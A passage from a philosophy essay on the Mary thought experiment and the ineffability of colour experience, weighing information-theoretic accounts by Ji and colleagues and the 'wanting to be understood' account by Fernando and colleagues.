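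The objection seems right, but the model can accommodate it. Martha could name her new knowledge but would have difficulty passing it on, because her new link connects the word "red" to a state of her own visual system, and the word can evoke a similar state only in a listener who has already had one. This version is also closer to how people talk. Someone who has just tasted pineapple for the first time doesn't usually say that they have learned something they can't identify.

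In the comments on *Seeing Red*, another reader asked why experience seems to be the only thing we must undergo to know everything about it. Nobody has to carry out photosynthesis or nuclear fusion to know everything about it. Somebody could also know everything about heart attacks without having one, except what a heart attack feels like. If everything physical has an objective description, as this reader takes physicalism to imply, it is odd that descriptions leave something out only when it comes to experience.

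The example of Martha provides part of an answer. Brains don't use fusion to represent the world, so undergoing it would not build any useful links in a person's mind, whereas seeing red builds links that lectures can't. People also need practice to acquire skills, which supports Lewis and Nemirow. But the reader was asking about knowledge of truths, which the model doesn't address. It explains why Martha reports having learned a truth, and the explanation would be the same whether her report was true or false.

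### How much detail words lose

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, treat the difficulty of describing an experience as a loss of information. They measure how rich an experience is by its entropy, H(S), the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to specify which experience it is. If M is what the person says about it, the loss is what M leaves open:

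H(S | M) = H(S) − I(S; M)

Here I(S; M) is the information that the experience and the words share. Suppose someone sees one of 1,024 equally likely shades, which takes 10 bits to specify, and their language has eight colour words, each covering 128 shades. A colour word conveys 3 of those bits and loses the other 7. Giving the shade's number on a chart of all 1,024 shades would lose none.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the brain loses information in two stages. Activity in working memory tends to settle into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Many different starting points lead to the same attractor, so the attractor contains less information than the activity that led to it. Describing the experience in words then loses more. For example, the report "a fat cat" leaves out the cat's colour, pose and surroundings.

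In a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, people who briefly saw a grid of letters could report only about four of them, but they could usually report whichever row the experimenter asked for just after the grid disappeared. Information about the other rows must also have been in their brains for a moment, even though they couldn't report it all.

On this account, ineffability is a matter of degree. Ji and colleagues state that experiences can in principle be described, even to a listener who has nothing in common with the speaker. This follows from their assumption that an experience is a finite set of numbers, which a long enough message could list.

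They also apply their theory to Mary. Suppose that Alice describes an experience to Bob. They prove that, on average, the number of extra bits needed to reconstruct Alice's experience from her words and Bob's brain is at most

H(S | her words) + K(Alice's brain | Bob's brain) + a constant

where K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of Alice's brain when given one of Bob's. If Bob has been blind from birth, K may be large. They suggest that Mary can't grasp Alice's account of red for a similar reason, and that what Mary gains when she sees red is closest to an ability.

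They may be right about the ability, but the formula gives little support for that view. It sets an upper limit on the loss, so a large difference between two brains allows a large loss but doesn't require one. Mary has studied everything physical about colour vision in brains like Alice's, and her own brain stores that knowledge. A short program could produce the relevant description by reading it out of her memory, which would make K small. Counting bits doesn't distinguish a brain that contains a description of a state from a brain that is in that state, and Mary's case depends on that distinction. Lost information can explain why people struggle to describe the taste of pineapple to each other, but the thought experiment assumes that Mary has all the information.

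### Wanting to be understood

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, try to explain why people find experience so puzzling. They too begin with lost information. By their figures, the optic nerve carries roughly 10 million bits per second, while the words an adult reads in a second carry about 190 bits, around 50,000 times less.

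They don't think this difference is enough to cause the puzzle. Chimpanzees can tell when they are unsure of something, but they show no sign of inventing signals to tell others what their inner states are like. People strongly want others to understand exactly how they feel, and keep creating new words and works of art to convey it. This desire leads them to expect too much of an explanation of experience. Normally an explanation succeeds if the listener understands how something works. But people are satisfied with an explanation of the look of red only if it reproduces the experience, which no explanation can do.

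On this account, experience is an exception because people judge explanations of it by a higher standard, which offers an answer to the reader who asked about photosynthesis. But the evidence that Fernando and colleagues cite, such as the distress of infants when a parent's face stops responding, mostly shows that people want to be understood. It doesn't show that this wish makes Mary's case persuasive. One could test that by checking whether people who care less about being understood are also less inclined to think that Mary learns something. The researchers accept that their account "neither proves nor disproves" a real gap between the physical facts and experience.

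### Hard to say, impossible to say, not physical

Discussions of Mary often move from the claim that a learned change is hard to put into words to the claim that nobody could put it into words, and then to the claim that the change isn't physical, but each claim needs its own evidence.

Something is hard to say if a full description would be too long or would need words that people don't have. The exact shade of a tomato is one example, and everything a large network has learned is another, if Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of it can't be compressed. A longer description or a better vocabulary would help in both cases.

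Knowledge is impossible to put into words if no description, however long, would give it to a listener. Mary's case is better support for the existence of such knowledge than cases where a description loses information, because she had the longest possible description before she saw red. Once she has seen it, she can truthfully tell a friend in another black-and-white room that she now knows what red looks like. The friend will understand and believe her, but won't learn from the sentence what red looks like.

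To show that the change isn't physical, one must also assume that someone could learn every physical truth from descriptions. Crane and others who think that the same thing can be known in two ways have no reason to accept that assumption. Being non-physical also wouldn't make something hard to describe. If ghosts existed, they would be non-physical, but people could still say how many there were and where.

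A scientist could still, in principle, list every synapse that changed in Mary's brain after she saw the tomato and explain how those changes enable her to recognize and imagine red. Mary could have studied this linking description in advance in her black-and-white room, and it could have correctly predicted every ability she was about to gain without giving her any of them.
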